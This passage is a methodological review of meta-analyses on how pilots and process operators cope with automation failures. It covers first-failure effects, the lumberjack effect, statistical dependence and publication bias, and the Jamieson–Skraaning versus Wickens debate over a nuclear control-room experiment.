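Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers had only 34 first events inside the cockpit, so the 95% interval for the difference between first and later events runs from about −17 to +18 points, even if every response was independent. An effect nearly as large as the pooled 19 points would fit these data. This uncertainty matters for automation research because autopilots and diagnostic aids usually show their failures on the instruments, not outside the window.

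### Events that are not independent

The chi-square test assumes that responses are independent. When a study had several events per pilot and didn't report the first one separately, Gore and colleagues divided all the misses by all the events, so a pilot who missed three events counted as three observations. Pilots in the same study also used the same simulator and instructions and usually faced the same event, which makes their responses more alike.

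Suppose, for illustration, that 12 studies supplied the 195 first events, about 16 each, and 12 different studies supplied the 625 later ones, about 52 each. If responses in the same study have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect reduces the effective number of first events by a factor of 2.5 and of later events by a factor of 6.1. The chi-square then falls from 24.7 to about 7. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls to about 4, which is barely significant. The published figure of p < 0.001 therefore overstates how firmly the data establish the effect.

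The researchers first treated each study's miss rate as one data point in an analysis of variance, which accounts for differences between studies. But a study with four pilots then counted as much as a large one, and some conditions contained only one or two studies. They switched to summed counts, which increased the sample size and the power. However, the apparent power came partly from ignoring the variation between studies, and one or two studies per condition are too few to show how large that variation is.

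The analysis of response times did treat studies as the unit. Three studies had timed both first and later events, and pilots took an average of 2.62 seconds to detect the first event and 1.50 seconds to detect later ones. These studies provided 281 responses, but with only three pairs of averages to compare, the difference was not significant (p = 0.25).

Gore and colleagues also compared pilots whose detection aid had failed with pilots who had no aid, which is the comparison in the meta-analysis most relevant to automation failure. Pilots relying on the failed aid took 7.65 seconds to respond, and pilots without an aid took 5.05 seconds. The data came from two studies with 72 responses in total, and p was 0.71. The researchers call this a classic complacency effect but note that it is not significant.

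### Checking the published statistics against each other

The accounts of the project disagree in several places. The figures from Hooey and colleagues for these comparisons match those from Gore and colleagues:

| Comparison | Gore and colleagues | Wickens and colleagues, journal article | Wickens and colleagues, conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and later events, anywhere | 0.48 and 0.29, chi-square 24.70 | 0.48 and 0.29, no test given | Not reported |
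| First and later events, outside | 0.50 and 0.23, chi-square 39.86 | 0.50 and 0.23, chi-square 24.7 | 0.50 and 0.23, chi-square 40.79 |
| All events, outside and inside | 0.29 and 0.39, chi-square 9.88 | 0.29 and 0.39, chi-square 9.88 | 0.55 and 0.19, chi-square 21.65 |
| First events outside, with and without highway display | 0.55 and 0.33, chi-square 7.01 | 0.55 and 0.33, chi-square 7.01 | 0.55 and 0.26, chi-square 20.46 |

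The raw counts resolve the discrepancy over 24.7. The totals for all events, 94 of 195 and 181 of 625, give a chi-square of 24.70, while those for events outside the window, 80 of 161 and 92 of 406, give 39.86. The journal article therefore reports the statistic for all events as the result of the outside-window comparison. Both values are highly significant, so the conclusion is the same, but the error affects an effect size calculated from the statistic. Dividing chi-square by the number of outside-window events and taking the square root gives a correlation of 0.21 instead of the correct 0.27.

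The conference paper counts 35 studies instead of 34, which may explain its figure of 40.79. Its location figures are harder to explain. They show more missed events outside the window than inside, which contradicts both the other accounts and the paper's own conclusion that events in the forward view had an advantage. The figures probably belong to another comparison.

The miss counts are also inconsistent for clearances that controllers sent to the cockpit both as text and by voice. Gore and colleagues list 19 misses out of 50 in one table, but the rate beside that count is 0.46, which corresponds to 23. Two other tables in their report also imply 23. Hooey and colleagues report a rate of 0.38, which corresponds to 19. One count must be an earlier version of the other, and the tables better support 23.

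The most serious mistake is in a formula for NASA's pilot model. Gore and colleagues suggest calculating the miss rate for truly surprising events by subtracting 0.12 from the rate for expected ones. A model that used this formula would predict that pilots miss surprising events less often than expected ones, the opposite of what the researchers found. The 0.12 also matches neither the 0.19 nor the 0.27 in their results.

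### A multilevel model

A better analysis would keep the individual responses and represent each study and each pilot explicitly. In a multilevel logistic model, the log-odds that pilot *i* in study *j* misses an event are:

log-odds of a miss = a + sⱼ + pᵢ + (b + dⱼ) × first + c × highway

Here "first" is 1 for a first event and 0 for a later one, and "highway" is 1 if the pilot had that display. The constant a is the starting level for a later event without the display. The term sⱼ is how much harder or easier study *j*'s events were than average, and pᵢ is pilot *i*'s tendency to miss events. The coefficient b is the average first-event effect, and dⱼ is how far study *j*'s effect departs from that average.

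In the constructed example, the odds of a miss are 1.5 in study A and 0.25 in study B, for both first and later events. The study terms account for that difference, and b is zero.

*Time reference in aphasia* is a worked example from another field where studies are also small. It combines individual patients' correct and incorrect answers in a mixed-effects logistic model that allows for variation between studies and between participants. It uses this model instead of the traditional approach, which calculates an effect for each study and averages the effects. The traditional approach assumes that those estimates are normally distributed and that their standard errors are known, which is doubtful when studies are small and very doubtful with eight pilots and a few misses.

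Researchers often assume that the study terms sⱼ vary at random around zero, regardless of which events each study tested. If the harder studies tended to test only first events, as the highway-display studies seem to have done, part of their difficulty would end up in b. The alternative is to estimate a separate constant for every study. Thomas, Platt and Benedetti (2017), in *A comparison of analytic approaches for individual patient data meta-analyses*, compared the two approaches in simulations. With separate constants, b comes only from comparisons within studies, so a study that tested only first or only later events contributes nothing to it. This would leave most of the 25 flight-simulator studies out of the estimate and make it much less precise, but differences between studies could not produce it.

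The pilot terms are also limited because each pilot has only one first event. The model has to use the later events to estimate how much pilots differ, and assume that they differed as much before anything had gone wrong.

The result would also be easier to apply to other situations than a fixed increase of 19 percentage points. Miss rates of 0.48 and 0.29 correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.3. If that ratio held everywhere, a first event would raise a miss rate of 10% to about 20%, and one of 50% to about 70%. The ratio may differ between studies, and the variation in dⱼ would show by how much. With an invented standard deviation of 0.8 on the log-odds scale, the ratios in 95% of studies would lie between about 0.5 and 11, so a designer could not assume that the average applied to a new cockpit. *Individual Participant Data Meta-Analysis for a Binary Outcome* (Debray, Moons and colleagues,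 2013) discusses which models to use when studies differ this much.

### What each study would have to report

Researchers can sometimes rebuild individual data from published counts. *Individual participant data meta-analyses should not ignore clustering* explains that if the outcome is yes or no and the factor has two categories, the number of participants and yes outcomes in each category is enough to create one row per participant. If each pilot in study A met only one event, the study becomes 50 rows, with 24 misses among the 40 first events and 6 among the 10 later events.

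Totals for each event are not enough when the same pilots face several events. If 20 of 40 pilots missed their first event and 12 missed their second, anywhere from none to all 12 of the second group could also have missed the first. Pilots would look much more consistent from one event to the next if all 12 had missed both than if none had. A study therefore has to publish how many pilots missed both events, only the first, only the second, and neither, or else provide one row of data for each pilot and event.

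| What to report for each response | Why the analysis needs it |
|---|---|
| Anonymous pilot code and order of the event | To link one person's responses and identify the first event |
| Whether the pilot noticed each earlier event | A pilot who missed the first event may still be unsuspecting at the second |
| Whether automation failed, and how | To separate automation failures from other surprises |
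| Location of the event and displays in use | To adjust for differences such as the highway display |
| Minutes and trouble-free trials before the event | To separate the length of the reliable run from time on task |
| Response time, or the moment at which observation ended | To apply the same miss criterion to every study |
| Flying experience and what the briefing revealed | To judge how surprising the event was |

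A study with eight pilots and three events each would need 24 rows. Such data are harder to get from old studies, because laboratories close and files disappear. But the 25 studies in the journal article came from only 18 publications, and Wickens was an author of 13 of the studies, so one request to his former laboratory might have recovered much of the information lost by pooling the counts.

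## What meta-analyses of imperfect automation show about failure performance

Most events in the pooled flight-simulator data were not automation failures. Two other meta-analyses cover only automation, one examining how reliable an aid is and the other how much of the work it does. Neither separated the first failure a participant encountered from later ones.

### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked how often a diagnostic aid can be wrong before people do better without it. Diagnostic aids, such as alarms, tell operators what is happening but leave the response to them. Wickens and Dixon took 35 data points from 20 studies. Each point compared performance with an imperfect aid to performance with no aid. They then fitted a straight line relating the benefit to the aid's reliability.

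The benefit of an aid rose steadily with its reliability and was zero at a reliability of about 0.70. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when people were busy with other tasks. Wickens and Dixon attribute this to busy people depending on an aid despite its errors to save attention for their other work.

This result is useful for a designer whose alarm will be wrong every day, but it contains almost no information about a first failure, which is only one trial among many. In a constructed example, an aid is right in 80 of 100 trials, and the participant handles all 80 correctly. The participant has a 60% chance of missing the first failure and a 20% chance of missing each of the other 19. The expected number of errors is 0.60 + 19 × 0.20 = 4.4, so accuracy is 95.6%. If the first failure had been as easy as the rest, accuracy would have been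 96.0%, so a first-failure effect of 40 percentage points lowers average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Accuracy over a whole session can also rise while people get worse at handling failures. If r is the aid's reliability:

overall accuracy = r × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when the aid is wrong)

| Constructed example | Aid right 80% of the time | Aid right 98% of the time |
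|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the aid is right | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy when the aid is wrong | 70% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.4% | 96.8% |

The more reliable aid is better overall, although people miss twice as many of its failures. A line fitted to overall performance shows the benefit but not the missed failures. Someone whose aid is wrong three times in ten finds this out within minutes, so the lower end of the line describes people who already expect errors. Extending the line to a reliability of 99.9% therefore would not describe how an operator whose aid has never been wrong responds when it first fails.

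### More automation and worse recovery

In a 2014 meta-analysis (published online in 2013), Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey examined the effects of increasing the degree of automation. They expected routine performance to improve and failures to do more damage, which they called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They found 18 studies that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Sixteen of these had measured routine performance, which is probably why later accounts sometimes give the total as 16. Only nine had measured performance after a failure.

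Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. They ranked the conditions in each study by degree of automation, with manual control always lowest, and then by performance. Two conditions received different performance ranks only if the original study had found a significant difference between them. Otherwise they tied. The correlation between the two rankings is Kendall's tau:

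τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √(all pairs × pairs that do not tie on performance)

Suppose a study compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which do not differ. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is tied, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82. A study that finds no significant differences gets a zero. Onnasch and colleagues averaged these correlations across studies and tested whether each average differed from zero in the expected direction:

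| Outcome | Studies | Average τ with degree of automation | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and where it is heading. The averages are all in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, and the clearest is the benefit in routine work.

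The evidence on failures is weaker. The nine correlations range from −1 to +0.33. Five are negative, two are zero, and two are positive, one of them only 0.03. The one-sided p-value for their average is 0.031, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Adding another study with a correlation of +0.33 would raise the one-sided p-value to about 0.057.

### What counted as a failure

Onnasch and colleagues defined failure performance as how well people did the task by hand after the automation had broken down completely. They excluded errors in which people followed wrong advice or overlooked something because the automation had given no alert. They counted these as signs of lost situation awareness, reasoning that the person had not realised the automation was wrong.

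The miss rates in a first-failure experiment therefore belong mostly in the situation-awareness row. The Berlin students who sent the wrong repair order that the aid had proposed made the kind of error that Onnasch and colleagues classified as lost awareness. The failure row fits the last block of the first Berlin experiment better, when everyone went back to working by hand. Students in that block knew that the aid was gone, so their performance shows how much diagnostic skill they had kept, not whether they would have noticed the aid's mistake.

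A pilot may fly well by hand once told that the autopilot has disconnected, but fail to notice the disconnection without being told. Another may notice at once but fly badly after years of little practice. An airline would give the first pilot a better alert and the second more manual flying, and an average that combined missed disconnections with poor manual flying would not show which was needed.

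Onnasch and colleagues did not code how many failures each person met or in what order. They did check whether any of the 18 studies had exposed participants to a failure during training, which affects how people handle automation, and found none. The data may still include later failures as well as first ones. Of the nine studies with failure data, Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment with air traffic controllers clearly had one automation failure per person, and its correlation is zero. Readers would have to check the original reports to find out how many failures each person met in the other eight.

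### What the ranks leave out

Ranking by significance makes the average correlation depend heavily on the size of the studies. An experiment that compares only two conditions contributes −1 if people do significantly worse with more automation and 0 if the difference is not significant. If automation does harm in every such experiment but each has only 34% power, the average will be about −0.34. The average would be much nearer to −1 if the effect were twice as large, or if the same effect were tested with more participants, so it does not measure how much worse people do. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse coding may have led them to underestimate the trends.

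Giving manual control the lowest rank causes another ambiguity. Suppose a study has a manual group and three groups with increasingly automated aids. If the manual group does significantly better than the three aided groups, which do not differ from each other, three of the six pairs of groups are in the opposite order and three are tied, so the correlation is −3 / √(6 × 3) = −0.71. The correlation is also −0.71 if the group with the most automated aid does worse than the other three, which do not differ. In the first case any automation does harm, regardless of its degree, while in the second only the highest degree does, so the two cases call for different designs. The correlation for situation awareness in the Berlin experiments is −0.71.

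The best-known finding of the meta-analysis concerns the difference between automation that only gathers and analyses information and automation that also chooses the action. Onnasch and colleagues picked out six studies that had compared the two kinds and found a correlation of −0.90 between degree of automation and failure performance, against −0.34 for all nine studies. They concluded that people should stay involved in choosing actions if having to take over by hand is a serious concern.

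But only two of those six studies measured failure performance: the Berlin experiments by Manzey and colleagues (−0.82) and a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (−1). The boundary is plausible, since people who choose their own actions have to keep track of the system to do it, but the evidence for it in failure performance comes from these two studies, both from the same laboratory. Without them, the average for the remaining seven studies shrinks to −0.17 (one-sided p of about 0.14).

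### Does the pattern hold for professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic process-control simulators, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies outside simple laboratory tasks. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 studies had tested anyone other than students. Calhoun and colleagues tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and Cummings and Mitchell tested military personnel whose expertise partly overlapped with the task. Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots.

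| Study | Sample | Routine performance (τ) | Failure performance (τ) | Situation awareness (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | 6 people | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 3 people per condition | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 20 controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |

These rows hardly resemble the overall averages, but with three people in a condition, a zero is almost inevitable unless the effect is very large. The one failure result is also unclear. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers tended to do better by hand than with the aid when it was unreliable (p = 0.14), but the ranking recorded this tendency as a zero. The unreliable condition also always came last, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. Before 2020, these 20 controllers were the only meta-analytic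 evidence on how professionals perform after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning also object more broadly that real plants and cockpits do not have a single degree of automation. They quote a working group convened for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had ranked cockpit automation in strict levels and later abandoned the practice. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off separately, and the combinations cannot be ranked from less to more automated. Onnasch and colleagues had recognised a version of this problem. They could not rank a system that does more of an early task against one that does less of a later task, and noted that none of the 18 studies made such a comparison, so the meta-analysis gives no guidance to designers who have to make one.

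### The nuclear control room experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported a test of eight crews of three licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire nuclear control room. Each crew worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system in four scenarios. They did one by hand and the other three with a computerised procedure system, using a different degree of automation each time. In every scenario, a valve stayed open when it should have closed.

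If the lumberjack effect applied, the crews should have handled the open valve worse and known less about the plant as the degree of automation rose. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on how crews handled the fault or on workload, and situation awareness went up with the degree of automation. An early account of what appears to be the same experiment gives a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for that trend, which means it accounts for about 30% of the variation that remains once differences between crews are set aside. This trend is the strongest part of their case, because low power can explain why an expected effect fails to appear but does not easily explain a large trend in the opposite direction.

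Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), raised five objections. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) The most important is that a valve in the plant failed while the automation, a procedure system, kept working. A working aid may well help a crew manage a broken valve, and a more automated aid may help more. To test the lumberjack effect, they argue, the procedure system itself would have had to disappear, suggest a wrong step or leave out something critical.

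The objection is good but incomplete. In many accidents, including those of the 737 MAX, the automation worked as programmed but something it depended on was broken. Experiments that allow only the aid to fail would leave those cases out. In the nuclear experiment, the open valve tested the crews' reliance on automation if they were relying on the procedure system to reveal the valve's state. If they could see its position just as easily in every condition, the experiment tested how well they troubleshoot.

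Jamieson and Skraaning's own classification points towards troubleshooting. In their 2018 table, they gave the then unpublished experiment a zero for routine performance and left the failure column blank. Two years later they described the same kind of result as failure performance, and Wickens and colleagues quote them as writing that the study included no measure of routine performance. It is hard to test a trade-off between routine and failure performance when the same observations can be classified as either. The lack of a routine measure was another of the five objections.

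Wickens and colleagues also criticize the measure of situation awareness, for which operators rated how important various readings had been after each scenario. They object that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The ratings also came after the crew had had time to work out what went wrong. The measure may therefore capture general knowledge of the plant, or hindsight, and this is the most likely alternative explanation for the upward trend. It would not explain why operators gave better answers after using more automation, unless the procedure system had drawn their attention to the right readings. That would be a benefit, but it is different from the awareness that helps people notice a failure as it happens.

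The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems, such as losing touch with what the system was doing, at higher levels of automation. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Experienced operators probably have a fair idea of when they are losing track, but in other experiments people's ratings have been a poor guide to whether they caught the failure.

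The last objection is that the study had low statistical power. Every crew worked in every condition, which gives more power than splitting the eight crews into separate groups. Even so, a comparison of two conditions with eight crews reaches 80% power only if the average difference between conditions is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. If the average difference is half that standard deviation, power is about 23%. The null results for fault handling and workload therefore rule out only very large effects.

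In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and still concluded that designers lack evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. They see no reason to dismiss null findings, because they suspect that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. But an experiment that could miss a moderate effect three times out of four cannot distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one. Their better argument is that anyone who wants to apply a laboratory result to a nuclear plant should have some evidence from people who run one.

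The other side also has evidence from outside the laboratory, since accident and incident reports often list lost awareness as a cause. But accident reports leave out the failures that crews handled well, and they cannot show how the same crews would have performed with less automation.

The experiment also could not have measured the response to a first failure, whichever side is right about the valve. Each crew met an open valve four times and, after the first scenario, would probably have looked for another, so only eight of the 32 observations were surprises. If Jamieson and Skraaning balanced the order of conditions evenly, two crews met their first open valve at each degree of automation. Most of the observations in an average over all four scenarios come from crews who already knew what to expect. If high automation harms people mainly at the first failure, that average would hide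 it.

### Studies that nobody published

Researchers and journals tend to publish significant results more readily than null ones. This publication bias compounds the exaggeration that comes from small samples. Suppose 100 laboratories run the constructed comparison of 50% and 25% with 20 people per group. About 37 will find a significant difference, averaging 40 percentage points, and the other 63 will find an average difference of about 16. If all the significant results but only a third of the others are published, a meta-analysis of the published studies will find a difference of about 31 points instead of the true 25. If only the significant results are published, it will find 40.

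The usual check for publication bias is to plot each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so the plot looks lopsided if those that found little or nothing are missing. This check requires an effect size and a standard error from every study. Onnasch and colleagues had only ranks, so they could not have made such a plot, and they report no other test for publication bias. Publication bias could also have affected Wickens and Dixon's line, since a laboratory that found no benefit from its new aid may not have wanted to write up the result.

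Two features of the 2014 meta-analysis probably limited the effect of publication bias. Onnasch and colleagues looked beyond journals and included one study that was still in preparation. Most of the studies also measured several outcomes, so a researcher could publish a significant result for one together with null results for the others. The averages include many zeros, among them 4 of the 11 correlations for situation awareness and 4 of the 12 for workload. Publication bias therefore mostly affects the result that researchers considered their main one. That was probably often failure performance, so its average is among the more exposed to this bias.

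Bias can also affect how people judge published evidence. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning listed the methodological weaknesses of studies that supported the lumberjack effect but not of those that contradicted it. Reviewers can guard against this by setting the criteria for a sound study before looking at its result, as in a preregistered meta-analysis.

### First failures compared with later ones

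Not all newer meta-analyses of automation cover failures. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined studies of drivers' mental workload, where they look, and how much they turn to other activities while partial automation is working. These measures bear on failures only indirectly. A driver who looks away more often is more likely to be looking away when something goes wrong, but one who is looking may still miss it.

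The pooled analysis of flight-simulator data is the main attempt to separate first events from later ones, but it largely compares first events in some studies with later events in others. Experiments avoid this problem when they include both people who have experienced a failure before and people who have not.

The two clearest experiments of this kind come from the same Berlin laboratory. Manzey and colleagues found a gap of 16 points between students meeting their first failure and students meeting their second. Bahner and colleagues found a gap of about 62 points between students who had only heard a warning and students who had met failures in training. Weighting the two by sample size gives an average of about 25 points, which describes neither experiment. The two gaps differ by about 46 points, with a standard error of 18, which is more than chance would easily produce. The experiments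 differed in the type of failure and in how many failures the exposed students had met, and two experiments are not enough to determine which of these mattered.

### How well the evidence supports each claim

The best-supported claim is that people who have been relying on automation cope worse when it fails than people who do the same task by hand. Separate experiments with a manual control group have found this in simulated flight and process control, with effects as large as the 36 points between aided and manual students in Berlin, so the claim does not depend on the fragile average of nine rank correlations. Publication bias has probably enlarged the published effects, but it would have to be extreme to have created all of them. The participants were mostly students, and the size of the effect among professionals is still unclear.

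The claim that people handle a first failure worse than later ones has less direct support. All the evidence for it has serious weaknesses. The flight-simulator comparison is confounded with the displays that pilots used, and the within-experiment comparisons are small and come from one laboratory. Still, all of these comparisons found worse performance on the first failure. That is a reasonable basis for including simulated failures in a training programme, since they take few resources, but not for promising a particular reduction in misses.

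No meta-analysis described here tests whether a higher degree of automation makes the first failure worse than later ones. Onnasch and colleagues found that performance after a failure was worse with more automation, but they did not record which failure it was. The harm could fall almost entirely on the first failure and disappear once people learn that the automation can be wrong. If so, exposing operators to a failure in training would remove most of the objection to high automation. But if the harm persists through later failures because people who seldom do the task lose the skill, a single exposure would change little. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an experiment that crosses the degree of automation with first and later failures, which takes a very large sample because the test is an interaction.
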